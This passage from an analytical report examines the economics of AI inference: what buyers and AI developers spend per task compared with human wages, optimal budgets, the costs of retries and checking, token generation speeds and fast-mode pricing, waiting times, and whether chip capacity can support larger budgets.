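Spending at OpenAI suggests 3% is too low for everyday research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that the dollar figures are based on OpenAI's public prices and that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of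 work each day for every researcher.

If those agents cost 3% of human wages, $2,400 would buy $80,000 of human work, or about 67 days of a junior researcher at METR's $150 an hour. To do that much, the agents would have to work 12 times as fast as a person and never fail. METR describes agents as typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the true ratio is probably several times higher than 3%. Some of the spending may also go on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and comparing that part with wages means little.

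To settle the disagreement, someone would need to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same scaffold, at several budgets announced in advance. They would have to record input and output tokens separately, use the prices customers paid at each model's release, and include failed attempts and the time people spent checking the work. If the total cost per success at each model's horizon rose faster than the human cost of the task, Ord would be right about the trend.

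The test would also need longer tasks. METR already publishes raw data from its runs, but it considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Redwood's method now has too few tasks near the strongest models' horizons, so the cost ratio is least certain for the models whose budgets matter most.

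## How much a task is worth spending on

If a model does a job for 3% of what a person would charge, the buyer can spend more on the model and still pay less than the person's price. But a sensible buyer will stop well before reaching that price, because each further gain in the chance of success costs more than the last, and at some point spending another dollar adds less than a dollar of value.

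### The budget that success justifies

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose success is worth *V* dollars to the buyer, failure is worth nothing, and the chance of success rises in a straight line against the logarithm of spending *C*:

*p*(*C*) = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*)

The buyer's expected gain is *V* × *p*(*C*) − *C*. One more dollar raises the chance of success by *b* / (*C* ln 10), which is worth *bV* / (*C* ln 10) to the buyer. Spending should therefore rise until that amount falls to one dollar, which happens at

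*C* = *bV* / ln 10

With *b* = 0.3, the slope on OpenAI's o1 chart, the best budget is 13% of the task's value, or $130 for a task worth $1,000. Spending the full $1,000 would add about 27 percentage points to the chance of success, which would be worth about $270 but cost an extra $870. Smaller errors are much less expensive. Spending twice the best budget lowers the expected gain by about $40, and spending half of it lowers the gain by about $25.

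If a person could do the job reliably, a success saves the buyer that person's pay, so *V* is the human cost. Spending could then rise from 3% to 13% of human cost, a factor of about four. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the best budget is only 4.3% of human cost, so buyers spending 3% are already close to it. AISI's slopes for large budgets were mostly around 0.1 or lower, at about 0.12 for expert mathematics and 0.01 for changes to real software.

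Cheaper compute doesn't change the best budget in dollars. If the price of compute falls tenfold, the buyer still spends $130, gets ten times as much compute for it, and gains up to 30 points. The price cut raises the whole line without changing what a further doubling of the bill would add. Dollar spending per task therefore rises only if tasks become more valuable or the slope gets steeper. (The 13-fold yearly price fall that Epoch AI reports reflects better models as well as cheaper compute, so it overstates how much more compute a fixed budget buys.)

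The derivation fails in several situations. The line is straight only over the middle of the range. If a model stops improving at $20, the buyer should stop near $20 whatever the task is worth. A $130 budget also loses money unless it brings the chance of success above 13%. The slope comes from a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, so the formula suits a buyer with many tasks who can't tell in advance which ones are hard.

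It also assumes that the buyer spends the whole budget every time. A buyer who can recognise success will stop when it arrives, and so pays the next dollar only in cases still unsolved. The best spending cap is then *bV* / ((1 − *p*) ln 10), where *p* is the chance of succeeding within that cap. At *p* = 50%, the cap is 26% of the task's value instead of 13%, although many jobs will finish for less.

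### Paying for repeated attempts

A model fails more often than it succeeds on tasks longer than its time horizon, so the buyer may have to pay for several attempts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time it would take a person. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The failure rate would be constant in this way if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole job.

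For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon *H*, the chance of success is 0.5^(*t*/*H*), and the average number of attempts per success is 2^(*t*/*H*). If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, the cost of a success relative to human cost is

0.03 × 2^(*t*/*H*)

| Task length, in horizons | Chance of success | Attempts per success | Cost ratio per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 6% |
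| 2 | 25% | 4 | 12% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 24% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16 | 48% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 96% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64 | 192% |

The cost reaches the human level at 5.1 horizons, which is a job of about 50 hours for a model with a ten-hour horizon. A tenfold price cut would add only 3.3 horizons to that limit, or 33 hours for this model, while doubling the horizon would add 50 hours. Doubling the horizon adds more because the horizon is in the exponent of the cost, while the price only multiplies it. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same conclusion with more pessimistic prices.

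These figures assume that checking is free. The essay instead assumes a person reviews every attempt, at 10% to 30% of the cost of doing the job by hand. Adding this review cost to the 3% sharply lowers the limit.

| Checking cost per attempt, as a share of human cost | Break-even length, constant failure rate | Break-even length, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 horizons | 10.1 horizons |
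| 10% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With checking at 20% and a constant failure rate, even free compute would raise the limit only from 2.1 to 2.3 horizons. A test suite can make checking code much cheaper. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

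The last column of the table allows for agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) found it implausible that a two-day task is just a longer version of a two-hour one, and refitted METR's data with a curve in which the chance of success is 0.5^((*t*/*H*)^*κ*). A *κ* below 1 means the failure rate falls during a task. The fitted *κ* was 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and the table uses 0.7. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong.

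That may have been premature. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. METR's curves therefore can't show whether failure becomes less likely as an agent works through a task.

Zhao's other point, which matters more to someone paying for retries, is that if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a failed attempt is evidence that this one is hard, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases in METR's data, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Putting Zhao's median estimate for recent frontier models into the formula, with a typical slope, gives a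 second attempt at a horizon-length task roughly a 14% chance of succeeding after a first failure, instead of 50%. The estimate rests on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

The cost of checking changes the best strategy. Suppose an attempt costs 3% of the human cost and checking it costs another 20%. The first attempt is worth making, because it costs 23% in total and has a 50% chance of saving the whole human cost. A second attempt would cost another 23% for only a 14% chance, so if the first fails, the buyer should give the job to a person. If an automatic test does the checking, the second attempt costs only 3% and is worth making. The limit of five horizons is therefore too high for anyone who needs one particular job done.

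### Whether human wages are the right ceiling

A person's pay limits what a buyer will spend on AI only if that person could deliver an equally good result by the time the buyer needs it, and often nobody can. A company whose website is down will pay far more than an engineer's hourly rate to have it working an hour sooner, and a specialist who is fully booked until spring can't be hired sooner at a normal wage. AI work that is better than a person's is also worth more than that person's wage.

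Discoveries are the clearest exception. The Erdős conjectures had been open for years, so nobody knows what the same proofs would have cost if people had produced them. Each of GPT-6 Astra's first results cost about $10,000, which has to be judged against the value of the result, and that is just as hard to estimate. Large software jobs are easier to price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, its test of rebuilding existing programs, cost $2,600 and took 19 days without human help. At $150 an hour, $2,600 buys about 17 hours of an engineer's time, and Epoch AI expects the same work to take an engineer weeks.

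For many everyday questions, wages are much too high an upper limit on spending. Someone who asks a chatbot about the plot of a film would not otherwise have hired a researcher. If the answer is worth ten cents, it is worth spending 1.3 cents on under the earlier formula.

Harmful failures also lower the most a buyer should pay for a task. Suppose a correct result is worth $1,000, a wrong one does $3,000 of damage, and the agent is right 80% of the time. The buyer should then pay at most the expected benefit, which is $800 − $600 = $200. Below 75% reliability, the job isn't worth attempting even for free. But each extra percentage point of reliability is worth $40, compared with $10 if failures did no harm. Harmful failures can therefore justify a larger budget for the jobs that remain worth doing, as long as the extra spending makes the agent more reliable.

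A more general argument for higher ceilings is that a task's value grows faster than its length. An agent that can run a whole project may be worth much more than one that can only do each part separately, because nobody has to divide up the work, pass on the context and put the pieces back together. Paying for AI at a constant hourly rate would not account for this extra value.

I find this plausible, but it can't support very steep increases in cost. On the flat part of Greenblatt's curve, doubling the task length takes eight times the spending, so value would have to grow with the cube of length to keep up. Retries are worse because their cost grows exponentially. If value matched human wages at the horizon and then grew with length to the power of 1.5, the break-even length without checking would rise only from 5.1 horizons to 6.4.

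There is also little evidence that value grows this way. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI warns that longer contributions aren't necessarily more valuable. Without AI, the engineers might never have done some of that work.

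### What buyers actually pay

Subscriptions are a poor guide to what people would pay for a task. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and uses about $1,000 worth of tokens from each, with somebody else covering the difference. After the fee, another task costs him nothing until he reaches a usage limit, so he has little reason to choose a cheaper setting.

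Large companies can't buy those plans, so their budgets are more informative. Uber caps spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package of $330,000. The 11% is a maximum for all of an engineer's work, so it isn't a cost ratio for any one task. But it suggests that companies paying list prices limit AI spending long before it approaches an engineer's pay.

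SemiAnalysis found no agreed spending level elsewhere, with company budgets ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some companies have switched their staff to cheaper default models and turned off the premium tiers, which suggests that the premium settings were not clearly earning back their cost.

The most widely repeated figure, a $300-a-day allowance at Apple, is weak evidence of what AI tokens are worth to the people using them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes it as a limit for some of Apple's software engineers and calculates that it would buy about 5 million output tokens a day from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6. But the original report, Saleem's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI*, relies on an anecdote about Apple's global sourcing teams, who deal with suppliers. It also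 says that managers increasingly single out people who use too little, so employees have a reason to use the allowance besides the value of the tokens. The full allowance would come to $75,000 per person over 250 working days.

Other companies had the same problem. The Star's *More more more tech workers max out their AI use* (2026) describes internal leaderboards of token use at Meta and OpenAI, and quotes a software engineer in Stockholm who thinks he spends more than his salary on Claude, at his employer's expense. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that vice-presidents at Microsoft, who rarely write code, ranked among its 20 heaviest users, and that one engineer there admitted to running up tokens for the sake of the ranking. A later issue, drawing on interviews with engineers at a large company and a start-up, reports that leaders at both had raised concerns about fast-rising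 token costs.

### Why AI developers may spend more on their own research

At OpenAI, spending has grown much faster. By Willison's reading of a chart the company published, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at public prices, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. In October, Epoch AI found that the total had recently been doubling roughly every month, which fits the later figures of $1,500 and $2,400 a day for the median researcher. Another year at that pace would bring the median from $2,400 to nearly $10 million a day, so the pace can't last that long.

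Much of this growth comes from running more agents rather than spending more on each task. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work, and by October they did 5.7. Over the same period, the median researcher's daily spending rose about fourfold. If average spending rose as much as the median, spending per agent-day roughly doubled. A more expensive model could explain that, and Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

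A developer can justify paying more than a customer would because an improvement in training methods applies to all of the company's later training. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate. A discovery that made all of that compute 1% more productive would have been worth about $50 million, and the formula with *b* = 0.3 gives a budget of $6.5 million for finding it. For a customer with a programming job worth $2,500, the same formula gives $325.

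Hiring people would still be cheaper in principle. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up in its small training contest cost only about $2,500 in human labor. But few people can do this work at the frontier, and a developer racing its rivals may value a month's lead at far more than a month's salaries. The developer can also train later models on the results of expensive runs, which customers usually can't do.

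The dollar figures also overstate what OpenAI gives up, because public prices include its profit margin. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes an OpenAI engineer whose agents ran up that bill in 30 days on an open-source project. OpenAI covered it as a research investment. Switching off a faster mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000, so a customer paying full price would have had to value the extra speed at about $1 million a month to justify using it.

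Developers still face a limit on spending, because the chips that run their agents could be used for other work. OpenAI says that when it restricted research on its Astra models in August 2026, the chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Chips in that much demand are expensive to use even for the company that controls them. As agents take over the research tasks they do well, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, which would make each further dollar spent on agents worth less.

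## How long users will wait, and how fast models can think

A buyer who decides that a task justifies a million tokens still has to wait for the model to write them. Each token in a chain of reasoning depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can't start on later tokens until the earlier ones are finished. At 40 tokens a second, a chain of one million tokens takes about seven hours, and one of ten million takes about three days.

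Forty tokens a second is a fairly typical speed for a leading model. Epoch AI's spot checks in May 2026 found 30 to 35 for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software company WorkOS timed whole coding runs and got 39 tokens a second through OpenAI's API and 28 through Codex. The faster columns below match services that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell.

| Tokens in one chain | 40 a second | 100 a second | 750 a second |
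|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 100 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | 22 minutes |
| 10 million | 2.9 days | 28 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 100 million | 29 days | 12 days | 37 hours |
| 1 billion | 9.5 months | 3.8 months | 15 days |

These times cover only the tokens a model writes. Many budgets also count the tokens it reads, which chips can process in parallel and therefore much faster. Epoch AI uses 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written as a typical ratio for coding agents. At that ratio, a budget of a million tokens includes about 38,000 written ones, or 16 minutes of writing. The largest MirrorCode runs used up to a billion tokens, and the model almost certainly read most of them.

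Even so, the wait could become a problem on the longest jobs. By AISI's round figures, an hour of human work takes a model millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. With Epoch AI's mix, a million tokens take 16 minutes to write, much less than the hour of work they replace, but a billion take 11 days, longer than a working week. AISI's figures are too rough to show at what task length the model becomes slower than a person.

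### Why a model can't simply write faster

To write each token, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. They also fetch the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for everything the model has read and written so far. The arithmetic for a single token is quick, so the speed depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver data.

Epoch AI uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

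One read of the model's weights can serve every user on the rack, so the operator batches users together and produces one token for each of them per pass. If a typical request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, each additional user adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds of memory time to a pass, to read that user's stored context.

Real racks are much slower than this. When Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 benchmark runs, memory delivered 30% of its rated speed, the arithmetic units managed 65% of theirs, and each token took a further 5 milliseconds of fixed delay. Putting those figures into the calculation, the time per token with *B* users is roughly

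5 + max(2.9 + 0.0017*B*, 0.0023*B*) milliseconds

The first term inside the brackets is memory time, and the second is arithmetic, including the work of reading the users' prompts.

| Users served at once | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second for the whole rack | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 12,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 180,000 | 2.0 |
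| 4,000 | 70 | 275,000 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 | 1.0 |

Nearly doubling the speed, from 36 tokens a second to 70, raises the cost per token by only about 30%, because at 36 the rack is serving so many users that arithmetic limits the speed. But going from 105 to 125 costs more than eight times as much, because by then each user is mostly waiting for the parameters to be read and for the fixed delay, and serving fewer users barely shortens either wait.

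Speculative decoding partly gets around this limit. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so each correct guess saves a full reading of the parameters. According to Epoch AI, good versions generate text three times as fast for a given number of users. They don't process prompts any faster, so the rack's total output rises only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and they help little when the arithmetic units are already busy.

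Long tasks make the problem worse because the stored context grows as an agent works. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce about a fortieth as many output tokens when each request has 128,000 tokens of context instead of 8,000. Part of that drop comes from processing the longer prompt, which an agent can often avoid by reusing stored results. Even so, tokens generated late in a long task tend to be slower or more expensive than early ones.

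### What faster answers cost

The table implies that a 2.5-fold increase in speed, from 36 tokens a second to 90, doubles the cost. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Fast mode*, lists the same trade-off for GPT-5.6 Sol, with up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, or $40 per million output tokens. *Fast mode for API Customers* adds a guarantee of more than 80 tokens a second for large customers. The match is partly luck, since Sol is a different model and its price includes a profit margin, but it suggests that moderate speed-ups are cheap to provide.

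Anthropic's prices have moved the same way. When Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison noted that it cost six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens, for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* now lists the same speed-up on Opus 5.5 for $40. The more capable Fable 5.2 costs $80 in fast mode.

Much larger speed-ups need different hardware. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer that holds both memory and arithmetic units, so data travels a much shorter distance. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a small coding model that ran on these processors at more than 1,000 tokens a second. By August, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the processors were running the full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. *Accelerating GPT-5.6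 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) puts that at five times the speed of Opus 4.8 in fast mode, though this is Cerebras's own comparison.

For Ultrafast, OpenAI charges business customers paying with credits six times the standard rate on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the newer GPT-6.2 models, it charges three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The German technology site Hardwareluxx lists standard GPT-6.2 output prices of $40 per million tokens for Astra and $10 for Sol in *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. If the sixfold multiple also applies to these prices, a million Ultrafast output tokens will cost $240 from Astra and $60 from Sol after February 2027.

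Whether fast mode is worth its price depends on what somebody would otherwise do during the wait. On GPT-5.6 Sol, it adds $20 to the cost of writing a million tokens and saves about four hours, which works out to $5 an hour. That is well worth paying if a $120-an-hour engineer can't continue without the result, but not if the agent works overnight and nobody looks until morning.

The advertised speed-up also applies only to writing. Anthropic says its fast mode mainly raises output speed and doesn't shorten the delay before the first token. Agents also spend time running tests, loading websites and waiting for approval. If tools take half of a run's time, writing 2.5 times faster cuts the total time by 30%, and writing 14 times faster cuts it by 46%.

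Faster hardware therefore greatly increases how much serial reasoning a model can do while a user waits, but this is mostly a one-time gain. Going from 40 tokens a second to 750 fits about 19 times as much reasoning into the same wait. Repeating that gain would require a system that writes 14,000 tokens a second.

### What parallel work can shorten

Running attempts in parallel adds much less delay than lengthening a single chain of reasoning. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of spending extra tokens on mathematics problems with a small open model. Writing many separate answers and choosing among them took only modestly longer than writing one. Beam search, which scores several partial solutions after each step and continues the best ones, was the most accurate method. It was also the slowest, because every branch must finish a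 step before any can continue.

Huang and colleagues then trained a program to choose a method for each problem. It maximised

accuracy − *a* × tokens − *b* × waiting time

where *a* and *b* set how much the user minds cost and delay. With no penalty on tokens, the program reached nearly 50% accuracy but took about 40 seconds per problem. As the penalties rose, it relied less on beam search and chose lighter methods with fewer attempts. A buyer in a hurry therefore stops short of the best result even when the tokens are cheap.

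Running attempts in parallel also uses more compute, on average, than running them one at a time and stopping at the first success. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 25% of the time, and an automatic test recognises success. Eight attempts run at once take an hour and have a 90% chance of at least one success. Running up to eight attempts one after another, and stopping at the first success, gives the same chance but takes an average of only 3.6 attempts, and so 3.6 hours.

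*ATEST* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) found the same trade-off with a program that adds answers in small batches until the leading answer looks stable. The program avoided unnecessary attempts, but its slowest responses took longer than when the model wrote all the answers in one batch. The paper also found that generating the same four answers used up to 4.1 times as much energy on a chip that was busy with other jobs, so running extra attempts when demand is low may save energy.

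Groups of agents can shorten a job if it divides into independent parts. OpenAI sells a setting called Ultra that uses maximum reasoning and may start additional agents. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in order and *n* agents share the rest equally, the job takes

*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*

of the time one agent would need. With 20% of the work in order, ten agents finish 3.6 times sooner and a hundred finish 4.8 times sooner, and no number of agents can make it more than five times faster. The formula also leaves out the time agents spend reading each other's messages.

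Searching documents, testing separate parts of a program and trying different proofs of one theorem are easy to do in parallel. Debugging usually isn't, because an agent needs the result of one test to decide what to try next. Experimental research has the same problem, and the experiments themselves add delay. Consistent with this, AISI found that shorter parallel attempts did worst in computer environments, where agents build on their earlier work.

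Progress in training can also relax the time limit, because a better model can shorten even the serial part by needing fewer steps. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's screen and controls, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. These are the company's own estimates, based on simulated delays.

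### What people will wait for

How long a person will wait depends heavily on whether they are sitting in front of the screen. The waits in this table are only illustrative, but they show how widely time budgets vary.

| Use | Wait | Tokens at 40 a second | Tokens at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 1 second | 40 | 750 |
| Chat | 30 seconds | 1,200 | 22,500 |
| Coding with a person watching | 5 minutes | 12,000 | 225,000 |
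| Research run overnight | 12 hours | 1.7 million | 32 million |
| Project left to an agent | 1 week | 24 million | 450 million |

Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as a rough minimum for a model to feel acceptable in chat. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer begins, so users can still wait a long time even when the model writes quickly. OpenAI's product design reflects this delay. On its credit plans, quick "Instant" answers are unlimited, and ChatGPT may switch to Medium effort for requests that need more reasoning if a business turns on automatic routing. Most people therefore get long reasoning only when the software selects it or they ask for it.

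OpenAI charges the same 10 credits for a GPT-6.2 message at Medium, High or Extra High effort. A user who picks a higher setting waits longer but pays no more, while OpenAI pays for the additional tokens. This pricing presumably works because many users prefer the shorter wait. If almost everybody chose Extra High, OpenAI would have to supply far more inference for the same revenue.

An impatient user is often better off with a model that doesn't reason, because a reasoning model that is cut off early can fail to give any answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) limited a small open model to 256 tokens in total, about six seconds of writing at 40 tokens a second. With thinking switched on, the model used all of them on reasoning, wrote no answer and scored 8.4%.

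Programmers use both ends of the range. Anthropic recommends fast mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, for live debugging and rapid changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. WorkOS timed coding runs that took 26 to 37 minutes, which is far too long to sit and watch but easy to accept for someone with other work to do. Background agents have made waits of hours normal because users can do other work in the meantime. OpenAI's agents already do several days' work for each researcher every day, so nobody can be waiting for most of them.

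Researchers have tolerated overnight runs mainly because they had no alternative. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is starting to let them fit several rounds into a working day. OpenAI sells Ultrafast, so it has an interest in making this claim. But it makes sense that researchers would pay for speed when each result determines the next experiment, since running three rounds a day instead of one could triple a project's pace even if the rounds themselves were no better.

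In real-time uses, a late answer may be worthless. OpenAI's examples for Ultrafast include diagnosing an ongoing outage, checking suspicious transactions and answering customers by voice. A voice assistant that must respond within a second can write only 40 tokens at ordinary speed, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. At 750 tokens a second it can reason briefly, but it still can't use a million-token budget in that time, however much the user spends.

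So waiting time leaves a lot of room for larger budgets in most paid work that a person can hand over and collect later. It already tightly limits chat and live conversation. Projects that take an agent weeks are most likely to reach the limit next, because a tenfold larger serial budget would mean waiting most of a year.

### Long attempts also slow down training

Long waits are a problem for developers even if they are willing to wait for answers, because they also slow reinforcement learning. A model can't learn from an attempt until the attempt is finished. More chips let a developer run more attempts at once, but they don't make one attempt finish sooner.

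In Lambert's figures from Microsoft AI, the median attempt takes 7 minutes for maths and science and 93 minutes for software engineering. If every training step waited for one attempt of median length, a developer could complete about 200 steps a day on maths and science and about 15 on software. A run of 350 steps, the length of the longer experiments by Cheng and colleagues, would take less than two days on maths and science and more than three weeks on software. The real difference could be larger, because a step that waits for a whole batch takes as long as its slowest attempt.

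If each attempt is a single chain of ten million tokens, one step would take about three days at 40 tokens a second, and 100 steps would take more than nine months. By then the developer would probably have a better base model and want to start again.

To lessen this problem, developers can continue training on finished attempts while slower ones are still running, although the late results then come from an outdated version of the model and are less useful for training the current one. They can also cap the length of attempts, or score intermediate stages of a job instead of waiting for the end. Running fewer attempts on each rack makes each one faster, but at the higher cost per token shown in the table above.

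All of these involve some loss, which is greatest on tasks that take days. A company may be willing to wait a week for an agent to finish a project, but a developer who waits a week for each round of feedback will improve that agent slowly.

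## Whether there are enough chips to serve larger budgets

A buyer with enough money and patience still needs chips to run the model on. For the industry as a whole,

total inference compute = number of tasks × average compute per task

so average compute per task can grow only as fast as capacity, divided by the growth in tasks. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and the number of tasks doubles, compute per task can grow only 1.7-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take more than four years. The table compares 3.4-fold growth with 4.6-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for agents' work in the year to mid-2026.

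| Yearly growth in tasks | Growth in compute per task if capacity grows 3.4-fold | If capacity grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 3.4 times | No change | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | Falls by 32% | Falls by 8% |

A small group of users can escape this limit for a while. If one kind of work takes 1% of all inference compute, its users can raise their budgets tenfold while everybody else loses only about 9% of their compute. If it takes 10%, a tenfold increase would use all inference compute. Similarly, RL compute could grow without taking much from other uses only while its share was small.

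### How many tokens the world's chips can write

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran the open model Kimi K2.6. It counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, and assumed that they ran in racks of 72 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens a second, all Blackwell chips |
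|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 read, 1,000 written (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 read, 1,000 written (long agent session) | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length. Total computing power grows at that rate and total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year, and the slower-growing of the two limits capacity growth in the long run.

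Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low, and others make it too high. It counts only Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but it also assumes that none of them are used for training. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, in which case GPT-5.5 would produce fewer tokens on the same chips.

Epoch AI used several proxies for demand. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research outlet Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing roughly tenfold a year. They probably include the tokens that models read as well as the tokens they write. If supply is counted the same way, 5 billion tokens a second was 3% to 8% of what the Blackwell chips could handle, depending on the request length.

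Yet companies were already rationing access, probably because many chips were busy with training or belonged to companies with other uses for them, the most popular models were larger than Kimi K2.6, and demand peaks during working hours. The token estimate is therefore a poor guide to when a shortage begins. The difference in growth rates matters more. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand rises from 3% of supply to 100% in a little over three years.

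Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The low figure is based on the tokens Meta's 85,000 employees used in a month, and the high one on Apple's $300-a-day allowance, which is weak evidence of what anybody needs.

The tenfold growth rate also needs careful interpretation. It counts tokens that providers served, so there was enough capacity for them. Some of the growth came from smaller models, and some may be text that agents reread. On OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and people used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which need far less arithmetic than new ones.

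Newer estimates put more weight on agentic inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak arithmetic at 8-bit precision. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, the measure assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 chip does the work of eight H200 chips from the previous generation.

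Such a large gain from one generation is unlikely every year. Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, to bring only about 2.2 times as much capacity per chip. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow about as fast, which is close to the estimate from May. The index also leaves out software problems. In a check with Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered about half the calculated output.

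### Why long reasoning uses more capacity than its token count suggests

Most of the fortyfold loss of output on long requests comes from assuming that the chips process the whole prompt again for every 1,000 tokens they write. Agents can often avoid this repeated processing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware on coding sessions in which the context grows beyond 100,000 tokens, but the chips process only the new tokens at each turn.

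Storing the old tokens still takes up memory. By Epoch AI's figures, 8,000 tokens of context for Kimi K2.6 take about 280 megabytes, so 128,000 tokens take about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 12.9 terabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 2,900 sessions of that length. With short contexts, it can serve about 10,000 users at 36 tokens a second each. Even if the rack never processed a prompt twice, long contexts would cut its total output at that speed by more than two-thirds.

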